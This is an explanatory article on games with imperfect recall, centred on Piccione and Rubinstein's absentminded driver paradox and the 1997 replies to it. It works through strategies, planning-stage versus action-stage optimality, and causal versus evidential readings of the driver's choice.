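# Imperfect-recall games, planning-stage optimality and the origins of updateless decision theory

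## Decision trees, strategies and forgetting

An agent can choose the best plan in advance and then, when the time comes to act, find that a different act looks better, even though its aims have not changed. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, gave game theory its best-known case of this, an absentminded driver who cannot tell one highway exit from another. Updateless decision theory addresses the same gap between plan and act. It proposes that an agent should keep to the strategy that looks best from its starting beliefs, whatever it learns later. How much the theory added to what game theorists already had is disputed.

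### Trees, information and payoffs

Game theorists represent a decision problem as a tree. It starts at a single point, the root, and each action leads along a branch to another point, until the tree ends and the agent receives a payoff. At some points the agent chooses the action, and at others chance determines it, with probabilities the agent knows in advance. Games with several players are also represented as trees, with each decision point belonging to one player.

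Farina (2024) illustrates this in *Foundations of extensive-form games* with Kuhn poker, a two-player card game small enough to draw in full. A dealer shuffles a Jack, a Queen and a King and gives each player one card, so there are six equally likely deals. One player opens by checking or betting a dollar, and the opponent responds.

A player who holds the Queen does not know whether the opponent has the Jack or the King. The tree contains a separate decision point for each of these deals, and game theorists group them into an information set, which is a set of decision points that the agent cannot tell apart when it is at one of them. The same actions have to be available at every point in the set, since otherwise the agent could tell the points apart by its options. The agent also cannot plan to act differently at different points in the set.

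An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before receiving some information. To update by Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies each possibility's prior probability by how likely that possibility made the information, then rescales the products to add up to one. On seeing the Queen, the player rules out four of the six deals and assigns probability 1/2 each to the opponent holding the Jack or the King. Suppose the player checks and the opponent bets, and that this opponent always bets with the King but only one time in three with the Jack. The products are 1/2 for the King and 1/6 for the Jack, so the probability of the King rises to 3/4.

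To value a plan, the agent multiplies the payoff of each possible ending by the probability of reaching it and adds the results. The total is the plan's expected utility, or expected payoff. Payoffs measure how much the agent wants each ending, so they already account for any dislike of risk.

### Perfect recall, imperfect recall and absentmindedness

In trees like these, what an agent remembers determines whether its plan can look wrong to it while it is carrying the plan out. Piccione and Rubinstein define an agent's experience at a decision point as the sequence of information sets it has reached and actions it has taken, including its current information set. An agent has perfect recall if its experience is the same at any two decision points in the same information set. The poker player who checks with the Queen and then faces a bet could be at either of two decision points, one for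 each card the opponent might hold. The player doesn't know which card that is, but has the same experience at both points and so has not forgotten anything.

An agent has imperfect recall when points it reaches through different experiences fall into one information set, so that it later lacks information it once had. *Conditional Recall* (2025) cites a 1999 result by Ritzberger that perfect recall is equivalent to three independent conditions holding together: players never forget what they did, they never forget what they knew, and past, present and future have an unambiguous meaning for them.

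*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a footballer who chooses to shoot left or right before the whistle, then chooses again just before kicking the ball, having forgotten the first choice. The shot can succeed only if the two choices match.

An agent can also forget something it knew. In one of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, chance moves left or right and the agent sees which. The agent may then continue to another decision, where it no longer knows what it saw. The same thing happens to someone who reads the platform number at home and can't recall it at the station an hour later.

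Absentmindedness is an unusual form of imperfect recall in which one run of events passes through the same information set more than once, so the agent cannot tell whether it has already been there. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan, 2020) gives a small example. An agent faces up to two decisions that look identical, each between actions *a* and *b*. It earns 1 if it takes *a* and then *b*, and 0 otherwise. An agent that could tell the two decisions apart would earn 1 every time, but this one has to follow the same instruction at both.

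Forgetting in this technical sense need not involve a bad memory. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that a driver might fail to realise he is at the 17th exit because he does not remember passing the 16th, or because he remembers every intersection clearly but cannot work out his position from those memories. They rule out notes and other external aids, because an agent that could leave itself a message would face a different tree.

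For several decades most game theorists assumed perfect recall. Interest in imperfect recall has revived among computer scientists, partly because they can build systems that forget in predictable ways. Tewolde and colleagues mention the first programs to beat top humans at no-limit Texas hold'em, which discarded unimportant details of earlier play to model the present in more detail. They also mention an AI driving assistant that has to judge how good a driver is but isn't allowed to store information about that person.

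### Pure, mixed and behavioural strategies

A strategy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each information set. Writers on updatelessness usually call it a policy. A strategy is planning-stage optimal, or *ex ante* optimal, if it has the highest expected payoff as judged before the problem begins.

A pure strategy assigns one action to each information set, including sets that the agent would never reach by following it. The opening player in Kuhn poker has six information sets with two actions at each, and therefore 64 pure strategies.

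An agent can randomise in two ways. With a mixed strategy, it draws one of its pure strategies at random before anything happens and then follows it. With a behavioural strategy, it randomises afresh each time it reaches an information set. In Kuhn poker, describing a mixed strategy for the opening player takes 63 independent numbers, while describing a behavioural one takes only six.

In a 1953 paper, *Extensive Games and the Problem of Information*, the mathematician Harold Kuhn introduced the distinction between perfect and imperfect recall and proved when the choice between the two methods makes no difference. As Foo and Schipper (2025) state the result, a game has perfect recall if and only if every mixed strategy has a behavioural strategy that reaches each point of the tree with the same probability. Perfect recall is enough because an agent that remembers its own actions can reproduce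 the effect of the opening lottery one choice at a time. At each information set, it chooses each action with the probability that the lottery would have picked it, given everything the agent has done so far.

The forgetful footballer cannot do this. A mixed strategy can put probability 1/2 on "left both times" and 1/2 on "right both times", so the two choices always match. A behavioural strategy that picks each side half the time produces a mismatch in half of all attempts. Against a goalkeeper who dives each way equally often, it earns an expected 0, while always choosing the same side earns 1. But a footballer who always chooses the same side is predictable, so the game has no Nash equilibrium in behavioural strategies, meaning no pair of such strategies where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. It does have one in mixed strategies. Tewolde and colleagues set mixed strategies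 aside because an agent that still acts on the opening lottery at its second decision has a form of memory.

Kuhn excluded absentmindedness by requiring that no two points in an information set lie on the same run of play, as Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2021) report in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form*. Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, state that without absentmindedness every behavioural strategy has an equivalent mixed strategy, but a mixed strategy may have no behavioural equivalent. A forgetful player can therefore lose, but never gain, by randomising at each decision instead of in advance. With absentmindedness, a behavioural strategy may also have no mixed equivalent. In the game with actions *a* and *b*, the pure strategies are "always *a*" and "always *b*", and no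 lottery between them produces *a* followed by *b*. An agent that tosses a coin at each decision produces that sequence a quarter of the time.

### Why randomising helps only an absentminded agent

In poker or a penalty shoot-out, randomising keeps an opponent guessing. An agent that faces only chance has no opponent, and the mathematician John Isbell showed in 1957 that such an agent can do better by randomising than by following its best definite plan only if it is absentminded. Piccione and Rubinstein restate this result as their Proposition 1 and give a short proof.

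A mixed strategy, which is a lottery over pure strategies, cannot have a higher expected payoff than the best of those strategies, because its expected payoff is an average of theirs. This holds however bad the agent's memory is.

For behavioural strategies, pick one information set and hold the agent's behaviour everywhere else constant. If there is no absentmindedness, each run of events passes through this set at most once, so the probability of any ending contains at most one factor that comes from the agent's choice there. The expected payoff therefore has the form

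γ + p₁γ₁ + p₂γ₂ + …

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the actions at this set, and the γ terms do not depend on them. This is again a weighted average plus a constant. The agent loses nothing by putting all the weight on the action with the highest γ. Doing the same at each information set in turn yields a pure strategy that is at least as good as the behavioural strategy at the start.

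The argument fails with absentmindedness because it assumes that a run of events passes through an information set at most once. If a run passes through the set twice, the probabilities of the two choices multiply. An agent that takes *a* with probability *x* in the game above has an expected payoff of *x*(1 − *x*). Both pure strategies, *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, earn 0. The best strategy is *x* = 1/2, which earns 1/4.

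Piccione and Rubinstein also prove the converse result that, for every tree with absentmindedness, some payoffs make randomising strictly better than any pure strategy. Every such tree has an ending that the agent can reach only by acting differently on two visits to the same information set. If that ending pays 1 and all others pay 0, every pure strategy earns 0, but any behavioural strategy that gives every action some probability will sometimes earn 1. Under some other payoffs, a pure strategy is still best.

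### The forgetful agent as a team

Isbell proposed a reading of these problems that involves no memory loss. In Piccione and Rubinstein's account of it, the decision maker is an organisation whose members share the same interests and act on different occasions. A strategy is the full set of instructions to the members. The organisation "forgets" because its members cannot communicate properly, or because it has to keep its instructions simple across a series of similar situations.

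Bridge is the standard illustration. North and South win and lose together but may not show each other their cards. Gimbert and colleagues model the pair as one player, who knows North's cards when bidding for North and forgets them when bidding for South. Carminati and colleagues compare a mixed strategy to partners who coordinate before the game starts, and a behavioural strategy to partners who each randomise on their own.

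A team like this is forgetful without being absentminded, since North always knows that he is North. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* that, as a result, a team with no opponents always has a best plan that is pure. A pure plan may not be best when the members cannot tell which of them they are. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, imagine a company that wants to find out what users like and installs the same recommendation software on many phones, which cannot contact one another during the day. If every copy follows the same pure strategy, all users see the same content and the company learns very little, so it does better if each copy randomises.

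The team reading also shows how a plan can be poor even when no single change would improve it. Suppose two members each choose left or right without communicating, and they earn 2 if both go right, 1 if both go left, and 0 if they differ. "Both left" is not the best plan, yet neither member can improve on it alone. Such a plan is action-stage optimal, meaning that no act can be improved on, as judged at the moment of acting, while behaviour at all other moments is held fixed. Piccione and Rubinstein use an example with this structure, in which one agent forgets its own first move. They contrast it with perfect recall, where a strategy is planning-stage optimal if no change to the action at any one information set would raise the expected payoff from there.

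Two general theories of choice differ on what an agent should hold fixed when it reconsiders a single act. Causal decision theory (CDT) rates an act by what it would cause. Evidential decision theory (EDT) rates an act by what one should expect given that one does it. In the setting of Tewolde and colleagues, a CDT agent that considers a change assumes that it will follow its old strategy at every other decision point, including others in the same information set. An EDT agent assumes that the change will apply throughout the set. This difference doesn't affect which strategies pass the test when there is no absentmindedness, but it does in the game with *a* and *b*. A CDT agent whose strategy is "always *a*" has a reason to take *b* now, because it may be at the later of the two decisions, where *b* would yield a payoff of 1. An EDT agent expects that if it takes *b* now, it takes *b* at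 both decisions, which yields 0.

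## The absentminded driver: the best plan and the view from the intersection

Piccione and Rubinstein's driver faces the same difficulty as the agent in the game with *a* and *b*. He is sitting in a bar, planning his drive home along a highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both exits, he can't turn back and must spend the night in a motel at the end of the highway, worth 1. The two intersections look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. He knows all of this before he sets off.

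### The plan made in the bar

The two intersections form a single information set, so the driver needs one instruction that covers both. If he does not randomise, he has only two plans. "Always exit" takes him off at the first exit and earns 0. "Always continue" takes him to the motel and earns 1. Continuing is better, but neither plan gets him home.

He can do better by leaving his choice at each intersection to chance. A behavioural strategy in this problem is a single number *p*, the probability of continuing whenever he reaches an intersection. He gets home if he continues once and then exits, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*). He ends up at the motel if he continues twice, which has probability *p*². His expected payoff is therefore

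4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6*p*, which is zero at *p* = 2/3. The best plan is therefore to continue with probability 2/3 at each intersection, which gives an expected payoff of 4/3. Tossing a fair coin at each intersection is almost as good, with an expected payoff of 5/4.

Tewolde and colleagues point out that finding the best plan under imperfect recall always means maximising a polynomial in the probabilities of the agent's actions. The driver's polynomial is one of the simplest.

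### Second thoughts at the intersection

Suppose first that the driver cannot randomise, and that he arrives at an intersection having decided always to continue. On this plan every trip passes both intersections, so he thinks he is equally likely to be at either. If he exits now, he has an even chance of 0 or 4, an expected payoff of 2. If he keeps to his plan, he gets 1. He now prefers to exit, although everything has happened as he foresaw in the bar.

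Piccione and Rubinstein observe that this reasoning undermines its own conclusion. If the driver exits whenever he reaches an intersection, he would have left at the first one, so he must be there now. Exiting there earns 0, so he should continue. But if he always continues, he may well be at the second intersection, and exiting looks better again.

Randomising doesn't remove the difficulty. Let *a* be the probability the driver gives to being at the first intersection, and suppose he assumes that the *p* he picks now will apply at this intersection and at any later one. If he is at the first intersection, his expected payoff is 4*p* − 3*p*², just as it was in the bar. If he is at the second, he gets 4 by exiting and 1 by continuing, which comes to 4(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 4 − 3*p*. Overall he expects

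*a*(4*p* − 3*p*²) + (1 − *a*)(4 − 3*p*)

The slope of this expression is 7*a* − 3 − 6*ap*, so the best choice is

*p* = (7*a* − 3)/(6*a*)

or 0 if that number is negative. When *a* = 1, the formula gives 2/3, the original plan. For any lower *a* the driver wants to continue less often than he planned, because he may already be at the exit for home.

The value of *a* is a self-locating belief, a probability about where one is in a known course of events. Piccione and Rubinstein mainly derive it from long-run frequencies. If the driver made the same trip many times, he would reach the first intersection every time and the second on a fraction *p* of trips, so 1/(1 + *p*) of his visits would be to the first. With the plan *p* = 2/3, this gives *a* = 3/5, and the formula for the best *p* then gives 1/3. The driver who decided in the bar to continue two times in three now wants to continue one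 time in three. By his own calculation, the switch raises his expected payoff from 8/5 to 9/5. Piccione and Rubinstein also consider another rule for forming such beliefs, and the conflict remains.

The gain disappears if he reasons the same way at every intersection. A driver who always continues with probability 1/3 has an expected payoff of 1 as judged from the bar, which is less than 4/3 and no better than driving straight to the motel.

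### The only answer that supports itself

Changing *p* also changes what the driver should believe about where he is. If he continues only one time in three, he reaches the second intersection less often, and *a* rises to 3/4. The formula then gives *p* = 1/2. But with *p* = 1/2, *a* falls to 2/3, and the formula gives *p* = 5/12.

Substituting *a* = 1/(1 + *p*) into the formula shows that a driver who has been following *p* wants to switch to 2/3 − *p*/2. Starting from 2/3, the successive answers are 1/3, 1/2, 5/12 and 11/24, and they converge to 4/9, the only value the formula leaves unchanged. *Modeling Limited Memory*, a book chapter by Rubinstein, reaches the same result by solving the equations for the belief and the best choice together. At *p* = 4/9, the driver gives probability 9/13 to being at the first intersection, and with that belief he does not want to switch.

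Judged from the bar, however, continuing with probability 4/9 has an expected payoff of 32/27 (about 1.19), while the best plan has an expected payoff of 36/27 (about 1.33). A driver who revises his plan until he sees no reason to change it again does worse on average than one who never reconsiders.

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) turn this into a test in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, a follow-up to their original article. In the test, a computer program works out the rational strategy at each intersection. Before carrying out its answer, it offers the driver a chance to replace it with another program, which will continue with some fixed probability from then on. If the first program computes the rational strategy, it seems that he should always decline. But suppose its answer is 2/3 and he believes he declined at any earlier intersection. Then any replacement with a probability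 between 0 and 2/3 gives him a higher expected payoff. Only a program whose answer is 4/9 never gives him a reason to accept. Piccione and Rubinstein don't take this as proof that 4/9 is rational, since it is easy to design a test that 4/9 fails, such as an offer made in the bar to replace 4/9 with 2/3.

### Two principles in conflict

Piccione and Rubinstein trace the paradox to two principles that both seem rational. The first is that someone who has chosen the best strategy need not check it again when carrying it out, unless their information or preferences have changed. The driver was certain in the bar that he would reach an intersection, and he still wants the same things, so on this principle he should keep to his plan. The second is that one should always maximise expected payoff given one's current beliefs, and on this principle he should change the plan.

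Economists already knew that agents sometimes abandon their own plans, but they usually explained this by a change in tastes. Robert Strotz's 1956 paper is the classic treatment. A person might intend to save next month's pay and then, once it arrives, prefer to spend it. In other cases, the person learns how a chance event turned out, and a different act becomes sensible. The driver fits neither pattern. He ranks home above the motel and the motel above the first exit throughout, and between the plan and the act he has only reached an intersection, with no chance event outside his control.

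Piccione and Rubinstein call commitment to the best plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior", but they take no firm view on how to resolve the paradox. They raise the option of rejecting the second principle for cases like this. In Leonard Savage's theory of choice under uncertainty, the possible states of the world must not depend on what the agent does. "Being at the second intersection" depends on what the driver does, because he gets there only by continuing at the first. Most of the replies published with their article instead dispute how much of his later behaviour the driver controls.

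Levati, Uhl and Zultan studied the problem experimentally and concluded that when people cannot commit in advance, their decisions under absentmindedness are prone to time inconsistency, so they do not reliably keep to their plan.

### Why the plan is worth more on arrival

The driver's estimate of his prospects also changes at the intersection, even if he keeps to his plan. Nine typical trips with *p* = 2/3 show why.

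| Where the trip ends | Trips | Intersections reached per trip | Payoff per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| First exit | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Home | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Motel | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The nine trips earn 12 in total, an average of 4/3 per trip. They include 15 visits to an intersection, 9 to the first and 6 to the second. Four of those visits belong to trips that end at home and eight to trips that end at the motel. The average payoff per visit is (4 × 4 + 8 × 1)/15, or 8/5. This is higher than the average per trip because every trip that earns anything reaches both intersections and so counts twice, while the trips that earn nothing count once.

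In the bar, the driver would consider a payoff of 4/3 a fair exchange for the trip. At an intersection he would refuse the same offer, although he was certain all along that he would reach one. Piccione and Rubinstein credit Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern with pointing this out.

*The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) shows that the same thing happens to someone with no control over the car. The passenger cannot tell two intersections apart, and at each one the car exits with probability 1/2. Before departure, the probability that the car will pass both is 1/4. At an intersection, the passenger believes it is the first with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3, which raises the probability of passing both to 1/3. Suppose a ticket costs $30 and pays $100 if the car passes both. The passenger should refuse it at the start, where it loses an average of $5, and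 buy it at an intersection, where it appears to gain an average of $3.33.

These choices do not contradict each other. A ticket offered at the start is equivalent to one offered at what the passenger knows is the first intersection, where it is a bad buy, but a ticket offered at the second intersection is a good buy. A passenger who buys at every intersection ends half of all trips with one losing ticket, a quarter with two losing tickets, and a quarter with two winning ones. This plan gains $5 per trip on average, so someone planning in advance would also choose it. Aumann and colleagues add an example without absentmindedness, in which ordinary forgetting guarantees that a probability of 1/3 will become 1/2.

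A change in value therefore does not imply a change of plan, or the reverse. The passenger's valuation of a ticket changes, but the best advance plan for buying tickets is still best at the intersection. The driver who cannot randomise wants to abandon "always continue" at the intersection, even though it is worth 1 to him both there and in the bar.

### When the plan and the later choice must agree

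Piccione and Rubinstein define a strategy as time consistent if, at every information set the agent reaches while following it, no other strategy for the rest of the problem has a higher expected payoff. The agent can consider changing all its later acts, whereas the test for action-stage optimality lets it change only one. The definition assumes that the agent can commit itself to the new strategy, which Piccione and Rubinstein concede would be naive in an agent that knows it may revise its plan again. The definition also doesn't compare strategies from the start of the problem, so a time-consistent strategy need not be the best plan. For the driver, the only time-consistent strategy is *p* = 4/9, and the only planning-stage optimal one is *p* = 2/3.

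This cannot happen in games with perfect recall. A well-known theorem states that a strategy in such games is planning-stage optimal if and only if it is time consistent.

If an agent has perfect recall, its best plan must be time consistent. For any information set that the agent reaches with some probability, the plan's expected payoff at the start has two parts, one from runs that miss the set and one from runs that pass through it. The agent will remember having been there, so it can change what it does afterwards without affecting its behaviour on the other runs. A change that looks better at the information set raises the second part and leaves the first alone, so it would also have looked better at the start.

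Conversely, a strategy that is best at every information set where the agent might make its first decision is also best overall. Only chance determines which of these sets the agent reaches, so its expected payoff at the start is an average of its expected payoffs at those sets, with weights it cannot affect.

The first argument fails in the driver's case. When he imagines that he is at the second intersection, he sees that a lower *p* gives him a better chance of getting home, but he ignores that it also makes him less likely to reach that intersection.

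The two kinds of optimality still agree under some forms of forgetting. Piccione and Rubinstein prove this for problems without absentmindedness that meet one further condition. If a chance move separated the runs leading to two points in the same information set, the agent must have passed through the same information sets on the way to each. Battigalli (1997) says more simply, in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, that the agent always remembers what it knew about chance moves but may forget its own choices.

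Forgetting its own choices does the agent no harm here because, without absentmindedness, it loses nothing by following a pure strategy, and if it knows that strategy, it can work out what it must have done. The earlier problem in which "both right" earns more than "both left" meets the condition. *Modeling Limited Memory* presents that problem as choosing a password and then having to repeat it. "Both left" is action-stage optimal but not time consistent, since an agent that can revise both choices at the first decision will switch to "both right".

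The condition is sufficient for agreement but not necessary. Kline, in *Imperfect recall and the relationships between solution concepts in extensive games*, calls it occurrence memory and notes that later work extended the result to a weaker requirement, a-loss recall. Under a-loss recall, an agent may forget other things as well, as long as each loss can be traced to its forgetting one of its own actions.

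### Forgetting what chance did

When an agent forgets what it knew about a chance move, its later choices can differ from the best plan even without absentmindedness. For instance, a poor plan can be time consistent. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, an agent has two opportunities to stop, and chance determines which comes first. At either one, the agent cannot tell whether it has already passed the other. If its strategy is always to continue, it must think it is equally likely to be at its first or second opportunity, and given that belief, continuing is best at both, even though the best plan is to stop at both. *Modeling Limited Memory* describes this as a "bad equilibrium" in the agent's mind, because the expectation of continuing at one opportunity justifies continuing at the other.

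The best plan can also fail the test. In Piccione and Rubinstein's Example 2, an agent sees chance move left or right, each with probability 1/2, and forgets the direction if it continues. Halpern and Pass (2022), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, call this the match-nature game, because an agent that continues does best by matching the direction chance took. The payoffs are as follows.

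| Chance moves | Agent stops | Agent continues, then picks left | Agent continues, then picks right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | 3 | −6 |
| Right | 2 | −2 | 4 |

The best plan is to stop if chance moves left, continue if it moves right, and then pick right. It earns 2 or 4 with equal probability, an average of 3. The alternative plan, which picks left, averages 2.5, and stopping in both cases earns 2.

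Now suppose that chance moves left. The plan is to stop and take 2, but the agent can see that continuing and then picking left would earn 3, so it wants to change the plan. Halpern and Pass point out that no single strategy looks optimal after both chance moves. The ideal is to continue and pick left after a move to the left, and to continue and pick right after a move to the right. The agent cannot plan to do both, because the final choice belongs to one information set.

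A driver who revises his plan at every intersection lowers his average payoff, but the agent in Example 2 would gain from revising. If it could revise its plan after seeing the chance move, and then carry out the revision, it would earn 3 or 4 and average 3.5, because it would be acting on information that it did not have at the start. However, it would also pick left at one point of an information set and right at another, which the rules of the tree forbid. Halpern and Pass conclude that if an agent can switch strategies and always knows which one it is using, the information sets no longer describe what it knows.

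Battigalli doubts the agent has a real reason to deviate. Suppose chance moves left and the agent continues anyway, intending to pick left. At the final choice, it has forgotten the direction and has no sign that it departed from the plan. Since the plan was to continue only after a move to the right, it will infer that chance moved right, pick right, and lose 6. To gain from deviating, it would need a way to inform its later self, which Battigalli thinks the game tree should include explicitly.

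Piccione and Rubinstein reply that someone who cannot pass on information may still be able to pass on an order. An officer at the front may have no way to describe the enemy's position to the artillery, but can still signal whether to fire. Similarly, a person may forget a detailed report and remember only the conclusion they drew from it.

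## What the driver controls when he reaches an intersection

In 1997 the journal *Games and Economic Behavior* published Piccione and Rubinstein's article alongside a set of replies. In their answer, Piccione and Rubinstein sort the replies by two questions that the game tree leaves open: whether the driver has a planning stage before he sets off, and whether, at one intersection, he can control what he will do at a later one. Their own calculation assumed that he plans in the bar and can still change his later behaviour once he is on the road. On those assumptions the best plan, *p* = 2/3, is no longer optimal at the intersection, and 4/9 replaces it. Most of the replies change one or both assumptions and find that 2/3 is still right at the intersection.

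### Choosing one act at a time

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept the planning stage but reject the assumption about control. They argue that the driver at an intersection can determine only what he does there, because he isn't at the other one. He also knows that he will follow the same reasoning at both. Because he is absentminded, he can coordinate the two choices only before he starts out. Piccione and Rubinstein's original article had described this rule as the modified multiselves approach, since it treats the driver at each intersection as a separate self who takes the other's behaviour as given. It is the test for action-stage optimality, and it holds the other decision points fixed, as a CDT agent would.

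Suppose the driver expects to continue with probability *q* at the other intersection. Long-run frequencies then give probability 1/(1 + *q*) to his being at the first. If he is there, exiting earns 0, while continuing takes him to the second intersection, where he can expect 4(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 4 − 3*q*. If he is already at the second, exiting earns 4 and continuing earns 1. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

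exit: 4*q*/(1 + *q*)

continue: (4 − 2*q*)/(1 + *q*)

When *q* is below 2/3, continuing is worth more, so he should continue for certain. But he would reach the same conclusion at the other intersection, which would make *q* equal to 1 and contradict the assumption that it is below 2/3. When *q* is above 2/3, he should exit for certain, which would make *q* equal to 0, again a contradiction. Only *q* = 2/3 is consistent. He then gives probability 3/5 to being at the first intersection. Exiting earns 4 with probability 2/5, an expected payoff of 8/5. Continuing has an expected payoff of 2 at the first intersection and 1 at the second, which also averages to 8/5 given his beliefs. Any random choice between exiting and continuing has the same expected payoff, so he has no reason to depart from his plan.

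In Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation, the same driver expects to gain 1/5 by switching from 2/3 to 1/3. The whole gain depends on the assumption that, if he is at the first intersection, switching also changes what he does at the second.

The driver's indifference is an instance of a general theorem that every planning-stage optimal strategy is also action-stage optimal. Board's *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* gives a counterexample, but only by dropping the usual requirement that information sets divide the decision points into non-overlapping groups.

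However, indifference is a weak basis for a recommendation. Schwarz (2008) points out in *The Absentminded Driver* that the driver is indifferent only if he is certain that he will use 2/3. Yet if every option is worth 8/5, nothing he can work out at the intersection favours 2/3, so it is unclear how he can be certain of choosing it. On Aumann and colleagues' account, he can be certain because he settled on 2/3 at the planning stage, in the bar. The planning stage is also needed to select a strategy when several are optimal at the action stage but some are worse than others. This leaves open whether having made a plan is itself a reason to follow it, as defenders of "resolute choice" believe.

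The rule also gives no answer to a driver who cannot randomise, because whichever act he plans, the other looks better. Aumann and colleagues did not consider this case particularly interesting, but Piccione and Rubinstein replied that the paradox is strongest here. They argue that rationality concerns choice from a given set of options, which may not include randomising.

Aumann and colleagues wrote that only some "mysterious psychic process" could let the driver determine what he does at an intersection where he is not. Piccione and Rubinstein's main reply is that the alternative is just as mysterious, because the driver has to believe that a change in what he does now is a one-off and gives no evidence of what he will do later in identical circumstances. They accept that the assumptions behind the rule are plausible, but see no compelling reason to treat them as the only way to understand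 the decision tree.

Aumann and colleagues also complained that nobody had described an explicit scenario in which the paradox arises. Piccione and Rubinstein answer that nobody could describe an explicit barber who shaves all and only those who do not shave themselves. If the scenario must include assumptions that guarantee consistent behaviour, it will by definition contain no paradox.

### Two agents in place of one driver

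Gilboa, in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, models the drive without a planning stage. He argues that it is always possible, and always better, to formulate a decision problem so that no sequence of events passes through the same information set twice. He treats the drive as a game between two agents of the driver who want the same outcome. Each is equally likely to be the one who acts at the first intersection. An agent who has to act doesn't know which intersection it is and can't influence the other agent.

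The game has one symmetric equilibrium, in which each agent continues with probability 2/3. Barton Lipman, another contributor to the 1997 issue, showed that Gilboa's approach and that of Aumann and colleagues reduce to the same calculation, as Deck and Sarangi (2006) report in *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab*.

But the game also has an equilibrium in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. Half the time, the agent who exits acts first, and the trip ends in the disastrous area. The other half of the time, the agent who continues acts first, and the other then takes the turning for home. The expected payoff is 2, compared with 4/3 from the driver's best plan. Neither agent would gain by changing. The one who continues acts only at the first intersection, where exiting would earn 0. The one who exits is equally likely to be at either intersection, and would get 1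 instead of an expected 2 by continuing.

The single driver cannot copy this arrangement, because he would have to know which of the two agents he was. Piccione and Rubinstein take the extra equilibrium as a sign that Gilboa has changed the problem. They think his game matches neither the physical situation nor any reasonable way of perceiving it, since they doubt that anyone would see the drive as a meeting of two selves, each equally likely to act first and each taking the other's choice as given. They add that a model made of separate agents removes the paradox by assumption, because it rules out control over a later intersection by definition.

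### Partial control and full control

Pierpaolo Battigalli and Joseph Halpern both keep the planning stage and let the driver revise more than a single act, within limits.

Battigalli's driver controls what he does now and what he will do at any later information set that his original plan could not have reached. He does not control what he will do at information sets that the plan can reach, because a later self there sees no sign of a change and follows the plan. A later self at an information set the plan could not have reached can infer that the plan has been abandoned. Battigalli calls a strategy "constrained time consistent" if no revision of this kind improves on it. He proves that every optimal strategy is constrained time consistent, and that every constrained time consistent strategy is action-stage optimal. The driver always expects to reach an intersection, so he controls only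 his current act, and the answer is again 2/3.

Piccione and Rubinstein agree that this suits a team whose members cannot communicate well. But they object, as in the case of the officer and the artillery, that an order may get through when information cannot.

Halpern lets the driver revise his whole plan, but only the first time he reaches an intersection. A driver revising his plan therefore knows he is at the first intersection, so he faces the same calculation as in the bar and gets the same answer. Halpern and Pass later adopted a similar rule for games with several players.

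Piccione and Rubinstein find this hard to make sense of. A driver who notices that he wants to change his plan might infer that he must be at the first intersection, since he would have made the change at the first opportunity. But then he should also draw an inference when he does not want to change it. If he reviews his plan and confirms it, he could have done the same one intersection earlier, so he cannot rule out being at the second.

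The opposite extreme from Aumann and colleagues' position is to assume that the strategy the driver picks now will also govern every later intersection. Lipman sets out this approach in his reply, and *p* = 4/9 is the only strategy consistent with it. Piccione and Rubinstein do not claim that the approach is correct, but they see no reason to rule it out in advance.

Piccione and Rubinstein conclude that the tree allows more than one reading. With perfect recall, it makes no difference whether the driver can revise his later acts or only the present one, so the standard model never had to specify this. It does matter with imperfect recall, and scholars have made different assumptions about it. Lipman likewise rejects the idea that there is one true way to model how a forgetful agent sees its situation. Piccione and Rubinstein agree with the economist Ken Binmore that the right approach will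 stay mysterious until theorists have satisfactory models of how players compute their decisions. They credit Halpern with the symposium's only attempt to enrich the standard model. The second part of his paper proposes a language for stating what an agent knows about the strategy it is using.

### When the choice is evidence about the other intersection

Later writers, mostly philosophers, returned to the question of what the driver can infer from his choice at one intersection about his choice at the other. Wlodek Rabinowicz stays close to Aumann and colleagues in *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003). He accepts that the driver evaluates his strategies differently once he is on the road, because his circumstances have changed, even though he expected the change. The driver may already have passed the first intersection, in which case it is too late to carry out a strategy at both.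 Rabinowicz argues that this only seems to give the driver a reason to abandon his plan.

Others let the choice count as evidence. If the driver picks *p* here, he can expect to have picked it at any earlier intersection and to pick it at any later one. His belief about where he is then changes with *p* as well. Putting *a* = 1/(1 + *p*) into Piccione and Rubinstein's formula gives

(8*p* − 6*p*²)/(1 + *p*)

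which is highest at *p* = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53. The 4/9 solution comes from a halfway position, in which the driver's choice affects what he does later but not what he believes he has done already. The table compares the three, all with beliefs based on long-run frequencies.

| What the driver holds fixed when he chooses *p* | Answer at the intersection | Expected payoff, judged from the bar |
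|---|---|---|
| His behaviour at the other intersection, whichever it is | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Only what he did at any earlier intersection | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| Nothing | 0.53 | 1.28 |

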